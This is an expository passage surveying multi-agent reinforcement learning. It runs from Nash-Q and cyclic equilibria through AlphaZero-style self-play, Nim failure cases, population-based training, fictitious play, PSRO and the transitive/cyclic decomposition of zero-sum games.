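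Hu and Wellman (2003), in *Nash Q-Learning for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, proved convergence under restrictions on every matrix game that arises during learning. Either all these games must have an outcome that gives every player its highest possible payoff, or all must have a saddle point, an equilibrium at which neither player suffers if the other deviates. The meeting game has neither. Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2003), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, found it hard to think of natural examples of games that meet these restrictions, beyond zero-sum games and games in which all players share one payoff. Bowling and Veloso add that nobody can predict whether the restrictions will continue to hold, because they apply to tables that are still being learned.

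The restrictions are sufficient for convergence but not always necessary. Hu and Wellman tested Nash-Q on two grid games that violated them. It always converged in the game with a single set of equilibrium Q-values, but sometimes failed to converge in the game with three. Even so, pairs of Nash-Q learners were more likely to find a jointly optimal path than pairs of ordinary Q-learners.

*Friend-or-Foe Q-Learning in General-Sum Games* (Littman, 2001) made the two favourable cases explicit by telling the learner whether the other player is a friend or a foe. Against a foe, the learner uses the minimax value, as before. With a friend, it uses the maximum of Q₁(s, a, b) over both a and b, assuming that the friend will help. Both summaries are non-expansions, so the tables converge in any game, but not always to useful values. In the meeting game, for example, two friend learners each expect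 2, but they go to their own favourite places and get 0.

Amy Greenwald and Keith Hall's correlated-Q (2003) uses the payoff in a correlated equilibrium, which a linear program can find. The algorithm still needs a rule for choosing among equilibria. In the meeting game, maximising the total payoff doesn't single one out, because both places give a total of 3. Maximising the smaller payoff selects a coin toss between the two places. Shoham and colleagues objected that the players may have no mediator to toss the coin. They also noted that correlated-Q had no convergence proof, although in experiments it usually reached equilibria that needed no mediator.

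### When Q-values do not determine a policy

*Cyclic Equilibria in Markov Games* (Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman, 2005) showed that the problem went beyond choosing among equilibria. Its example has two states and a single stationary equilibrium. Only player 1 acts in state 1, and only player 2 acts in state 2. The acting player can keep the game in the current state or send it to the other, and the discount factor γ is 0.75.

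| State and action | Player 1's reward | Player 2's reward |
|---|---|---|
| State 1, player 1 keeps | 1 | 0 |
| State 1, player 1 sends | 0 | 3 |
| State 2, player 2 keeps | 3 | 1 |
| State 2, player 2 sends | 0 | 0 |

No pair of deterministic stationary policies is an equilibrium. If player 2 keeps, player 1 does best to send, and player 2 then does best to send as well. But if player 2 sends, player 1 does best to keep, and player 2 then does best to keep, which leads back to the first case. In the only stationary equilibrium, player 1 sends with probability 2/3 and player 2 with probability 5/12.

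At that equilibrium, both of player 2's actions in state 2 have a Q-value of 4, so its Q-values give it no reason to send 5/12 of the time rather than always or never. The choice matters to player 1, which gets 7 if player 2 keeps and only 3 if player 2 sends. Player 1 is indifferent in state 1 only when player 2 sends 5/12 of the time.

Even both players' Q-tables together do not determine the equilibrium policy. If player 1's reward for sending rises from 0 to 0.25 and its reward when player 2 keeps rises from 3 to 3.25, player 2 now has to send half the time, but every Q-value at equilibrium stays the same. Zinkevich and colleagues prove that every game of this kind has a counterpart with different rewards and a different equilibrium policy but the same equilibrium Q-values, so a learner that stores only Q-values cannot recover the equilibrium, however accurate the values are. They note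 that storing state values as well might avoid the problem.

This cannot happen in a zero-sum game. One player's Q-values are the negatives of the other's, so whenever player 2 is indifferent between two actions in a turn-taking state, player 1 is too, and it doesn't matter which one player 2 picks. With simultaneous moves, every minimax solution of the Q-table guarantees a player the same value.

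When Zinkevich and colleagues ran value iteration on random general-sum games, it often cycled through a fixed sequence of policies instead of converging. In 26% of the games with ten states and three actions per player, none of the eight update rules they tried reached a stationary equilibrium. But the cycles were usually equilibria themselves when played in reverse order. One correlated-equilibrium rule found such a cyclic equilibrium about 99% of the time.

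### Why the mediator is unnecessary in zero-sum games

In a two-player zero-sum game, players can drop the mediator without losing anything. Let μ be a coarse correlated equilibrium of a matrix game with payoffs A(a, b), let u be its expected payoff to the maximising player, and let p and q be the two players' separate parts:

p(a) = Σ_b μ(a, b) and q(b) = Σ_a μ(a, b).

If the maximising player opts out, its opponent's action still follows q. Opting out does not improve the player's payoff, so every action a′, and therefore every mixture of actions, yields at most u against q. If the minimising player opts out, it faces p, and by the same reasoning p yields at least u against every action or mixture. These two bounds imply that the payoff is exactly u when the players use p and q independently. Neither player can do better by changing strategy alone, so (p, q) is a Nash equilibrium.

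*A Proof that Coarse Correlated Equilibrium Implies Nash Equilibrium* (MacQueen, 2023) also covers the approximate case. If neither player can gain more than ε by opting out, then no strategy earns more than u + ε against q, and p earns at least u − ε against any strategy. Neither player can therefore gain more than 2ε by deviating from (p, q).

The proof depends on the single number u, which bounds one player from above and the other from below. In the meeting game, a shared coin toss gives each friend 1.5, but if they toss separate coins, they average only 0.75 each. Player 1 could then get 1 by always going to the café, so the separate parts are not an equilibrium.

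The result applies to learning through regret, which is how much more a player's best single action would have earned over the same rounds than the player did. If both players' average regret goes to zero, their record of play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium. In a zero-sum matrix game, their average policies therefore approach a Nash equilibrium, even if their current policies keep cycling.

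The argument extends to zero-sum Markov games if the mediator draws a new joint action at each step, based only on the current state. A player who opts out then faces an ordinary Markov policy, and the same inequalities hold for expected returns. *Zero-sum Polymatrix Markov Games* (2023) proves this with the same bound of 2ε. If the original equilibrium holds only from the starting state, so does the new one, and the policies may be poor in rarely visited states.

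More care is needed if the mediator's draws are linked across states. Suppose it tosses one coin at the start and tells player 1 to go left everywhere or right everywhere. Player 1 then goes left half the time in each state, but tossing a new coin in each state is a different policy and can have a different return. To keep the guarantee, player 1 must toss its own coin once and stick to the result. For the same reason, averaging a learner's past policies means drawing one whole policy at random, not averaging the action probabilities in each state.

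The number of players matters too. Any two-player general-sum game becomes zero-sum if we add a third player who has no choices and whose payoff is minus the sum of the other two players' payoffs. The three-player version of the meeting game is therefore zero-sum but has all the difficulties of the original.

### Equilibrium or the opponent at hand

An equilibrium may be the wrong goal even where it is easy to define, because an equilibrium player can fail to exploit a weak opponent's habits. In *Multiagent learning using a variable learning rate*, Bowling and Veloso (2002) proposed that a learner should be rational and convergent. A learner is rational if it converges to a best response whenever the other players settle on stationary policies, and convergent if it always settles on a stationary policy itself. Minimax-Q is not rational, and Q-learning does not reliably converge against another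 learner. If all players have both properties, they can only settle at a Nash equilibrium.

A learner using WoLF ("Win or Learn Fast") shifts its policy towards the better action, slowly when it is winning and quickly when it is losing. Suppose both matching-pennies players adjust in very small steps, with player 1 starting at 50% heads and player 2 at 90%. Player 1, who wins when the pennies match, moves towards heads, and player 2 moves towards tails. With equal learning rates, player 1 reaches 90% by the time player 2 is back at 50%, and the two circle the 50/50 equilibrium forever. If players learn four times as fast when losing as when winning, player 1 reaches only 70% by the time player 2 is back at 50%. Each quarter-turn halves the distance to the equilibrium, so the policies spiral in to it.

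Bowling and Veloso proved convergence only for repeated matrix games with two players and two actions each, and relied on experiments for the rest. General guarantees are hard to obtain. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, points to theorems that rule out convergence to Nash equilibrium in general games when learners adapt without regard to each other's payoffs. Positive results are still concentrated in the classes of games that suited Nash-Q. For instance, *Actor-Dual-Critic Dynamics for Zero-sum and Identical-Interest Stochastic Games* (2026) shows that players who observe only their own payoffs can reach equilibrium in both of those classes.

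Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2006), in *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?*, credited Bowling and Veloso with the first formal criterion in the field. They thought it too weak, because it guarantees nothing against opponents who never settle on a fixed strategy, and also too strong, because an exact best response to an arbitrary opponent may be out of reach. They also objected more broadly that researchers proved convergence to equilibrium without explaining what purpose this served. They separated five possible aims: computing equilibria, describing how people learn, finding learning rules that are in equilibrium with each other, coordinating a team, and earning a high reward against a given class of opponents. Many algorithms serve the first aim better than the last. *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games* observes that these algorithms often require coordination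 and heavy computation that self-interested players would not undertake.

Shoham and colleagues also argued that a player teaches its opponent as it learns. In the game below, the row player earns more by playing Down, whatever the column player does.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |
| Down | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |

If the row player always plays Down, an attentive opponent learns to play Left, and the row player gets 2 per round. If the row player always plays Up, the opponent learns to play Right, and the row player gets 3. In a zero-sum game, the row player cannot gain by influencing an equilibrium opponent this way, because the opponent's strategy limits the row player to the value of the game whatever the row player does.

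The best argument against equilibrium play in zero-sum games is the rock-paper-scissors tournament. Shoham and colleagues cite a 2005 championship in Toronto with 495 entrants, whose winner claimed to read opponents' minds, and conclude that an equilibrium player would not win, which is a little unfair. An equilibrium player throws at random, so it always has an even chance of winning a match. In a knockout with about nine rounds, it would win the tournament about one time in 500, as often as the average entrant. A player who reads opponents' habits can win more often.

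They preferred a learner that earns near-optimal payoffs against a chosen class of opponents, nearly the minimax guarantee against everyone else, and good results against copies of itself. Stone (2007) replied in *Multiagent learning is not the answer. It is the question* that multi-agent learning covers more than game theory can usefully frame. The dispute is narrower in the zero-sum case because everyone can agree on what a minimax policy guarantees. The remaining question is how much of that guarantee to risk for a bigger win over a weak opponent.

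### How hard equilibria are to compute

Zero-sum games are also easier to solve computationally. Shapley's procedure solves one linear program per state in each pass. With γ = 0.9, every 22 passes cut the error by a factor of ten, regardless of the number of states. For any fixed discount factor, the work therefore grows only polynomially with the size of the game and the number of correct digits. The bound worsens as γ approaches 1, and with γ = 0.99 each extra digit takes about 230 passes.

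In general-sum games, finding a Nash equilibrium is hard even with a single state. The problem is complete for PPAD, a class of search problems that always have a solution, and researchers believe no algorithm can solve it in polynomial time. But a linear program can find a coarse correlated equilibrium of a matrix game, which raised hopes that these equilibria would also be tractable in Markov games.

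*The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* (Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang, 2022) showed that stationary coarse correlated equilibria are hard to compute in general-sum Markov games. Finding a joint policy that is an equilibrium from every starting state is PPAD-hard, even approximately and even with two players who take turns and a fixed discount factor. When only one player acts in each state, there are no simultaneous actions to correlate, so the problem is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium. If the policy only has to be an equilibrium on average over starting states, the paper's hardness result for a constant error depends on an unproved conjecture.

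Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* that the problem remains PPAD-complete even without turn-taking, when one player alone controls how the state changes and both players affect the rewards. In these games the mediator can correlate the players' actions, and the players' marginal strategies in a coarse correlated equilibrium need not form a Nash equilibrium.

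The problem becomes easy again if the policy may depend on time. One can cut the game off at a horizon beyond which discounting makes the rewards negligible, then solve each step as a matrix game, working backward from the last. Algorithms such as V-learning also find coarse correlated equilibria efficiently, with policies that generally depend on the history of play. Farina and colleagues note that in games with a single controller, it is enough to select a stationary policy for each player by a shared random draw at the start, and that learners with vanishing regret can efficiently find a suitable distribution for the draw.

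## Self-play in games with full information, from checkers to AlphaZero

Checkers, chess and Go avoid most of the difficulties of general-sum games. They are zero-sum, the players take turns, and both see the whole board, so a player never needs to randomise. But games like these have far too many positions for a table like minimax-Q's. Backgammon, for example, has more than 10²⁰. The programs in this section replace the table with a formula or a neural network that can also score positions that did not come up in training, and they learn mostly by playing against themselves. The convergence proof for minimax-Q assumes a table, so it does not cover these programs.

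### Samuel's checkers program

Arthur Samuel's checkers program for the IBM 704 looked a few moves ahead and scored the resulting positions with a weighted sum of features. It then worked back to the current position, taking the highest score on its own turns and the lowest on its opponent's. It learned the weights by playing one copy of itself, A, against another, B. A adjusted its weights after every move, while B kept its weights fixed for the whole game so that A faced a stationary opponent. If A won, B adopted A's weights. If A lost, the program could make large changes to A's weights and try again.

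Samuel also tried memorization, storing 53,000 positions with their scores. This helped in the opening and the endgame, but in the middle game nothing in the scoring favored a quick win over a slow one. Samuel fixed this by slightly reducing a position's value for each move of look-ahead, which serves the same purpose as the discount factor γ.

The memory version learned from human opponents and book games as well as from itself. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, Samuel (1959) reported that a program could learn to play better than its author in 8 to 10 hours of machine time. Good amateurs called the program "tricky but beatable". In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, Samuel (1967) reported that it still could not outplay the masters, even with better methods.

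### TD-Gammon

Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program used a neural network to estimate the value V(s) of a position. To choose a move for either side, the network scored the position after every legal move, and the program played the best one for that side. After a step from s to s′, it changed each weight w of the network by

α [V(s′) − V(s)] ∂V(s)/∂w,

which moves the old estimate towards the newer one. At the end of the game, the actual result takes the place of V(s′). The full method, called TD(λ), also corrects the estimates for earlier positions in the game, by an amount that shrinks with their distance.

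Training began with random weights, so the network at first played at random, and games could last thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 in human play. It still learned to hit exposed pieces and play safe within a few thousand games. After 200,000 games, a network with 40 hidden units, given only the raw board position, played at a strong intermediate level. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, rates it equal to Neurogammon, an earlier program trained on expert games using hand-designed features.

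TD-Gammon itself combined self-play with Neurogammon's features, so it was not free of human knowledge. Its results against leading players were:

| Version | Games | Net result |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (1991) | 51 | lost 13 points |
| 2.0 (1992) | 38 | lost 7 points |
| 2.1 | 40 | lost 1 point |

These are small samples of a game with a lot of luck, but expert analysis of individual moves supported the results. TD-Gammon also changed how people play. For 30 years, experts had played an opening roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 by moving a piece to where the opponent could easily hit it. TD-Gammon chose a different move, and by 1995 nearly every expert had switched to it.

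Tesauro attributed much of the success to the dice, which produce varied positions however the players play and help even random games finish. He warned that without dice, a program might see only a narrow set of positions and develop a "horrible strategy" that works well against itself. Researchers had already seen such failures in checkers and Go.

### The AlphaZero loop

DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned from self-play alone and after three days beat the original AlphaGo 100 games to 0, as the robotics company Skild AI recalls in *Physical Self-Play* (2026). *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) then presented AlphaZero, a more general version that also learned chess and shogi (Japanese chess). It was given the rules but no human games.

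1. The network looks at position s from the side of the player to move. It gives each move a probability p(a) and predicts the result v, between −1 for a loss and 1 for a win.
2. The program runs 800 simulations, each of which follows one line of play from s. At every position on the way, it takes the move with the largest Q(s, a) + c p(a) √N / (1 + N(a)). Here N(a) is the number of earlier simulations that took move a, N is the total for all moves, Q(s, a) is the average evaluation of the positions they reached, and c sets the weight of exploration. On reaching a new position, the simulation stops, and the network's prediction for that position enters the averages along the line.
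3. The visit counts become the search policy, π(a) = N(a)/N. The program draws its move from π.
4. The same network plays both sides to the end of the game, which gives the result z: 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.
5. For each position, training adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + k‖θ‖². The first term pulls the prediction towards the result and the second pulls the proposed moves towards the search's choice. The last, with a small constant k, keeps the weights from growing too large.

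Suppose the network gives move X a probability of 0.8 and move Y 0.2, but the simulations through X average −0.1 and those through Y average 0.3. With c = 1, after eight visits to X and two to Y, the totals are about 0.18 for X and 0.51 for Y, so the next simulation goes through Y. If the averages hold, Y will have about 93% of the visits after 800 simulations. Training then raises the network's probability for Y from 0.2 towards 0.93, and the next search of a similar position starts from better move probabilities.

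This resembles policy iteration, a standard method for Markov decision processes. Policy iteration computes the value of the current policy in every state, switches to the action that looks best by those values, and repeats. In AlphaZero, the network learns the value of its current play from game results, and the search improves that play. Silver and colleagues themselves use the phrase "AlphaZero-like policy iteration" when describing a related program for the board game Hex.

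The procedure would solve any game that must end if its values were exact and it visited every position. The first pass would correct the choices one move from the end, the second those two moves from the end, and so on back to the start. The finished policy can be deterministic because only one player chooses at each position. AlphaZero uses randomness to explore during training, but in matches it plays the move its search visited most.

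AlphaZero only approximates this procedure. It estimates values from single games, relies on the network to generalise to new positions, and learns nothing directly about positions that never come up. As a further safeguard, AlphaGo Zero required a new network to win 55% of its games against the best one so far before it could generate training games. AlphaZero dropped this test and always generated games with the latest network.

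| Game | Self-play games | Training time | Opponent | Won | Drawn | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 44 million | 9 hours | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | 21 million | 34 hours | AlphaGo Zero after three days | 60 | – | 40 |

Training times were short because of the hardware, which included 5,000 of Google's specialised chips for generating games alone. In the chess match, AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions a second, while Stockfish examined 70 million. AlphaZero needed a separate network for each game, and *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network that has learned chess cannot play Go well.

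### Why winning does not prove an equilibrium

Exploitability depends on the best possible opponent, and Stockfish was not designed to beat AlphaZero. Silver and colleagues also started matches from the 12 most popular human openings, and AlphaZero came out ahead from each, but these matches were still against Stockfish.

Self-play can also leave a program's weakness undetected. In a hypothetical game, White can either take a draw at once or play a sharp move, to which Black has 20 replies. One reply draws and the others lose. If a few bad early games lead the program to rate the sharp move as a mistake, it stops playing it as White and so never learns the right reply as Black. Every training game then ends in a draw, as the network predicts, and its error in predicting results falls to zero. If the program replies at random, an opponent who plays the sharp move will beat it 19 times out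 of 20. Exploration during training makes such gaps less likely, but in a game the size of chess it can't reach every position.

Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's design, showed a gap of this kind in a game against Stockfish. Zhou and Riis (2022) show a position in *Impartial Games* in which White can force checkmate in five moves. The network preferred another move, and Leela missed the mate even after examining more than a million positions. A conventional chess engine would find it almost instantly. In Go, opponents trained to beat the program KataGo have since exploited its gaps.

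Zhou and Riis call a program a "champion" if it gets the best possible result against any opponent from the starting position, and an "expert" if it finds the best move in every position that can legally arise. A champion's policy played on both sides is an equilibrium from the start of the game. A champion can avoid positions it plays badly, but it must still handle any position its opponent can force.

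### Where AlphaZero's method stalls

Nim is one of the few games in which we can check every move, because mathematicians solved it long ago. Players take turns removing any number of counters from one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. A player can find the best move by writing the heap sizes in binary and counting the ones in each column. The player to move is losing if every count is even, and otherwise can win by making them all even. With heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, the columns for ones and eights have odd counts, and removing the whole heap of 9 makes both even.

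Zhou and Riis built an AlphaZero-style program for Nim, trained it on three boards, and then tested whether its network could classify positions as winning or losing.

| Starting heaps | Possible positions | Simulations per move | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 | 3,840 | 50 | 90% |
| 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, 11 | 46,080 | 60 | over 60% |
| 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, 11, 13 | 645,120 | 100 | about 50% |

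A network that predicted a win from every position would also score 90% on the smallest board, since only 384 of the 3,840 positions there are losing for the player to move. The network's choice of moves is better evidence. Its top-ranked move was right far more often than a random one on the smallest board, but hardly more often than chance on the largest.

On the seven-heap board, the program's rating against its own past versions stopped rising after about 420 rounds of training. The starting position has three winning moves, and the search favoured none of them even after more than four million simulations. The network gave nearly equal probabilities to all moves and values near zero to the positions they led to, so it did not usefully guide the search.

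Overconfidence caused a different failure on the five-heap board. With heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, the only winning move is to take seven counters from the last heap, but the network put 97.4% of its probability on taking eight. It correctly evaluated taking eight as a losing move, but after four million simulations the winning move had still received almost none of the visits.

Zhou and Riis blame parity, whether a count is odd or even. Covering part of a Go board usually leaves some clue about who is ahead, but covering part of a Nim position can remove every clue. Two control experiments support this explanation. In one, they replaced the network with a table on the five-heap board, and the program chose moves about twice as accurately. In the other, they changed the rules so that each player owned certain heaps, which makes taking one counter at a time the best strategy. The network learned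 this strategy within ten rounds.

Zhou and Riis showed that a program can keep improving against earlier versions of itself while learning little about the correct moves. Their rating measures only that improvement, so it cannot establish that a program is a champion by their own definition. They do not claim that AlphaZero's method can never master Nim. They used small networks on modest hardware, and the design made the order of the heaps matter when it should not.

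### Simulated robots and the choice of opponent

In *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017) applied self-play to simulated bodies, a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid. The bodies raced to opposite goals, tried to get past a blocker, wrestled in a sumo ring or took penalty kicks. Both players act at once and neither observes the full state, so the argument for a deterministic policy no longer applies. The games are also not quite zero-sum. In sumo, the winner gets 1,000 points and the loser −1,000, but both players get −1,000 for a draw.

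A humanoid that cannot stand will almost never win by accident, so Bansal and colleagues first rewarded basic skills such as standing and walking, then phased out these rewards over the first 10 to 15% of training. After that, only the result of the contest counted. The humanoids learned to duck under a blocker's arms and to fake a kick, although they were never rewarded specifically for either.

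When each side trained against the other's latest version, one side often pulled ahead early and the other never recovered. Bansal and colleagues instead drew each opponent at random from its past versions, so that a policy had to keep beating old opponents as well as new ones. To find out how far back to go, they trained sumo policies on four ranges of past versions and matched them against each other. The table gives the average share of bouts won, with draws not counted as wins.

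| Past versions used as opponents | Humanoid | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| Latest only | 25% | 34% |
| Most recent fifth | 40% | 36% |
| Most recent half | 63% | 36% |
| All | 35% | 50% |

Training against the latest opponent worked worst for both the ant and the humanoid, but the best range of opponents differed between them. Bansal and colleagues suggest this is because an untrained ant is still a useful opponent in a small ring, while an untrained humanoid falls over.

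Even when trained against sampled past versions, a policy could, after long training, become specialised against its particular opponent and do badly against one from a separate run. Past versions from one run share a history, so they offer limited variety. Bansal and colleagues therefore trained three policies together, each also playing against the others and their past versions. The best humanoid from such a group clearly beat the best of three trained separately, but training together made little difference for the ant. *Efficient Competitive Self-Play Policy Optimization* (2020) later found that, for sumo ants, training four or eight policies together worked better than sampling one policy's past versions at random.

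### Humanoid soccer in 2026

In September 2026, Skild AI announced that it had used self-play to teach soccer to S1, its general-purpose robot model. In simulation, the model's only objective was to score against recent versions of itself. It learned to dribble past defenders, shield the ball, tackle and get up after a fall. After 140 years of simulated play, the company transferred the policy to a real humanoid robot and challenged it to a match.

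S1 had already trained on human data before it learned soccer. Humanoids Daily's *Skild AI’s S1 Learns Soccer* (2026) adds that it practised dribbling and kicking before self-play began, with a separate reward and a human reference for each drill. Bansal and colleagues had also taught basic skills before rewarding only the result. They found that training against a wider range of past opponents worked better for humanoid sumo than training against recent ones alone. Skild AI's announcement doesn't include such a comparison.

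The model sets the robot's joint angles 50 times a second, so 140 years comes to about 220 billion decisions. Littman trained each of his 1994 soccer policies for a million steps. Skild AI reports that its robot can play people and other robots, but it gives no match scores and doesn't describe a test like Littman's challengers.

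## Fictitious play, policy populations and leagues, 2015 to 2019

Suppose a program learns rock-paper-scissors by always switching to the best response to its latest policy. It starts with rock, then switches to paper, scissors and back to rock. Every new policy beats the one before it, but after a thousand rounds the program is as easy to beat as it was at the start. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, point out that self-play relies on the assumption that a policy which beats its predecessor also beats all the earlier ones. That assumption fails in rock-paper-scissors because scissors beats paper but loses to rock.

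In principle, chess and Go avoid this cycle. Heinrich and Silver (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games*, note that exact best responses to the latest policy converge to an equilibrium in finite zero-sum games with full information, but not generally in games with hidden information or simultaneous moves. For those games, researchers kept the old policies and trained against a mixture of them. Their methods differ mainly in how the mixture is chosen.

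### Fictitious play

George Brown proposed fictitious play in 1951. In each round, a player finds the best response to the average of the opponent's past play. After k rounds, the new average gives weight k/(k + 1) to the old average and 1/(k + 1) to the newest response.

In rock-paper-scissors, two players who start alike keep making the same moves, so one history describes both. A win scores 1 and a loss −1. If two moves are equally good responses, the players choose the one they have played less.

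| Round | Move | Rock, paper, scissors so far | Best response to the average | Exploitability of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rock | 1, 0, 0 | paper | 1 |
| 2 | paper | 1, 1, 0 | paper | 1/2 |
| 3 | paper | 1, 2, 0 | paper or scissors | 1/3 |
| 4 | scissors | 1, 2, 1 | scissors | 1/4 |
| 5 | scissors | 1, 2, 2 | scissors | 1/5 |
| 6 | scissors | 1, 2, 3 | scissors or rock | 1/6 |
| 7 | rock | 2, 2, 3 | rock | 1/7 |
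| 8 | rock | 3, 2, 3 | rock | 1/8 |
| 9 | rock | 4, 2, 3 | rock or paper | 1/9 |
| 10 | paper | 4, 3, 3 | paper | 1/10 |

After ten rounds, the average strategy is 40% rock, 30% paper and 30% scissors. An opponent who always plays paper wins 40% of the time and loses 30%, for an average payoff of 0.1. The moves still cycle, but each cycle shifts the average strategy less. The speed of convergence depends on how ties between best responses are broken. If players keep their current move whenever it is tied for best, the exploitability after ten rounds is 0.3.

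Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the players' average strategies in fictitious play converge to an equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum matrix game. The last iterate does not converge here, because the player's best response in each round is a single move that always loses to its counter. A learner therefore needs a way to play its average strategy.

In 2015, Johannes Heinrich, Marc Lanctot and David Silver showed that, in a game with many steps, a single policy can reproduce the behaviour of a learner that draws one of its past policies at random before each game. The single policy weights each past policy by the chance that the past policy's own choices lead to the current situation. Suppose one poker policy always stays in until the second round of betting and then raises, while another gets there one time in ten and then folds. When an equal mixture of the two reaches the second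 round, it raises with probability 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 91%, because a player who has come that far is probably following the first policy.

### Two networks for poker

Heinrich and Silver's neural fictitious self-play approximates fictitious play with two networks for each player. One estimates Q-values and supplies a best response, and the other imitates the player's past best responses and so plays their average. Both players learn at the same time.

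1. Before each game, the learner picks the best-response network with probability η = 0.1 and the average network otherwise.
2. It stores every step of the game in a memory of recent play, and the best-response network learns from that memory by Q-learning. The opponent also plays its average 90% of the time, so the network learns to answer something close to the opponent's average.
3. If the learner is using the best-response network, it also stores its own actions in a long-term memory, which trains the average network.

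The long-term memory keeps a random sample of everything it has received, so early and late best responses are equally likely to be in it. When Heinrich and Silver kept only recent actions, learning diverged. The 10% share also matters, because a learner that always played its average would have no new best responses to imitate, while one with η = 0.5 stopped improving too early.

Heinrich and Silver tested the method on Leduc poker, a small game with six cards and two rounds of betting. The method reached an exploitability of 0.06, measured as the average payoff of best responses to the learned policies. DQN, a standard neural version of Q-learning, remained highly exploitable, and even the average of its policies did not approach an equilibrium. They suggest this is because DQN trains only on games played by its current policy, which cover a narrow and rapidly shifting set of situations.

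The program played Limit Texas Hold'em, a full-sized poker game, without hand-made measures of card strength. It lost to each of the top three programs from a 2014 competition, by 52, 17 and 14 thousandths of a big blind per hand (the big blind is a forced bet). By the same measure, a player who always folds loses 750, and expert humans typically win 40 to 60 in high-stakes online games. Heinrich and Silver call this result competitive with superhuman programs, which seems fair for the two narrower losses. But these matches do not measure exploitability. The version tested also always took the average network's most likely action, which makes it more predictable than the average strategy that fictitious play calls for.

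### Double oracle and PSRO

Fictitious play gives every past policy the same weight, however bad it was. The double oracle algorithm, which Brendan McMahan, Geoffrey Gordon and Avrim Blum published in 2003, chooses the weights by solving a smaller game. It keeps a set of policies for each player and finds an equilibrium of the matrix game in which players may use only those policies. It then computes each player's best response to that equilibrium, allowing any policy in the full game. It adds these responses to the sets and repeats until no response does better than the equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, starting from rock alone, it runs as follows.

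| Policies in the set | Equilibrium of the small game | Best response in the full game |
|---|---|---|
| rock | always rock | paper |
| rock, paper | always paper | scissors |
| rock, paper, scissors | each a third of the time | nothing earns more than 0 |

The algorithm reaches the exact equilibrium after adding two policies, while fictitious play only gets closer to it. In a finite game the algorithm always finishes, because each round either adds a new policy or ends the search. But it may have to add every policy first, as it does here. If each policy is a complete plan for playing poker, there are far too many to add, so the algorithm is practical only if an equilibrium needs just a few of them.

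Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, turned double oracle into a method for neural networks called policy-space response oracles (PSRO). An oracle is a procedure that returns a best response, and PSRO uses reinforcement learning as its oracle. PSRO plays its stored policies against each other to estimate the payoffs of a small game in which each player chooses one of those policies. A solver uses these estimates to give each policy a weight. A new network then trains against opponents drawn according to those weights and is added to the set.

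PSRO reduces to several older methods, depending on how it weights the policies. Equal weights give fictitious play, and equilibrium weights give double oracle. Putting all the weight on the latest policy leads to the rock-paper-scissors cycle. Lanctot and colleagues preferred to keep some weight on every policy, because a response trained only against an equilibrium may play badly in parts of the game that equilibrium play never reaches.

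In Leduc poker, PSRO at first reduced exploitability faster than neural fictitious self-play, but it then levelled off, and neural fictitious self-play ended with lower exploitability. PSRO won more against a set of fixed opponents, including a random player. Lanctot and colleagues suggest that PSRO may give up some closeness to equilibrium in order to exploit weak opponents.

### Partners who fit each other

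Lanctot and colleagues also measured how much two policies that learn together come to depend on each other. They repeated the training several times with different random seeds, then paired policies from separate runs. In one of the games, laser tag, a player scores a point by hitting another player twice with a beam. The table gives the two players' combined score.

| Laser tag map | Trained together | From separate runs | Loss |
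|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 30.4 | 20.0 | 34% |
| Medium | 23.1 | 9.1 | 63% |
| Large | 20.2 | 5.7 | 72% |

The policies had trained in the same way and differed only by chance, but on the largest map they lost almost three quarters of their score when paired with an unfamiliar partner. A parallel version of PSRO cut the losses to 6%, 8% and 15%.

The laser tag results show how far a policy's score can depend on the partner it trained with, but they don't show that the policies were exploitable in a zero-sum sense. A player who is hit loses no points, so the combined score can rise or fall, and a low score may mean only that two players who had not trained together rarely met. In two other games, in which players collected apples or walked to a destination, players who had not trained together scored almost as well as those who had.

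### Ratings and cycles

Balduzzi and colleagues represent a game by a function φ(v, w), the score of policy v against policy w. A game is transitive if policies can be given ratings f such that φ(v, w) = f(v) − f(w). It is cyclic if every policy's wins and losses cancel on average. They prove that every symmetric zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part.

Suppose A beats B 80% of the time, B beats C 80% of the time, and A and C are even. Let φ(X, Y) be X's probability of beating Y minus one half, so that φ(A, B) = φ(B, C) = 0.3 and φ(A, C) = 0. If each policy's rating is its average φ against all three policies, counting a match against itself as 0, then A is rated 0.1, B 0 and C −0.1. Differences in rating account for 0.1 of A's advantage over B, 0.1 of B's over C, and 0.2 of A's over C. The remainder is a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by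 0.2. A rating list would therefore put A above C, although they are even.

The disc game is purely cyclic. Each policy is a point (v₁, v₂) in a disc, and φ(v, w) = v₁w₂ − v₂w₁. A point beats every point less than half a turn anticlockwise from it, so the best response to the latest policy is the point on the edge a quarter turn clockwise from it. A self-play learner that moves to the best response at each step returns to its starting point every four steps. The centre draws with every point and is the equilibrium.

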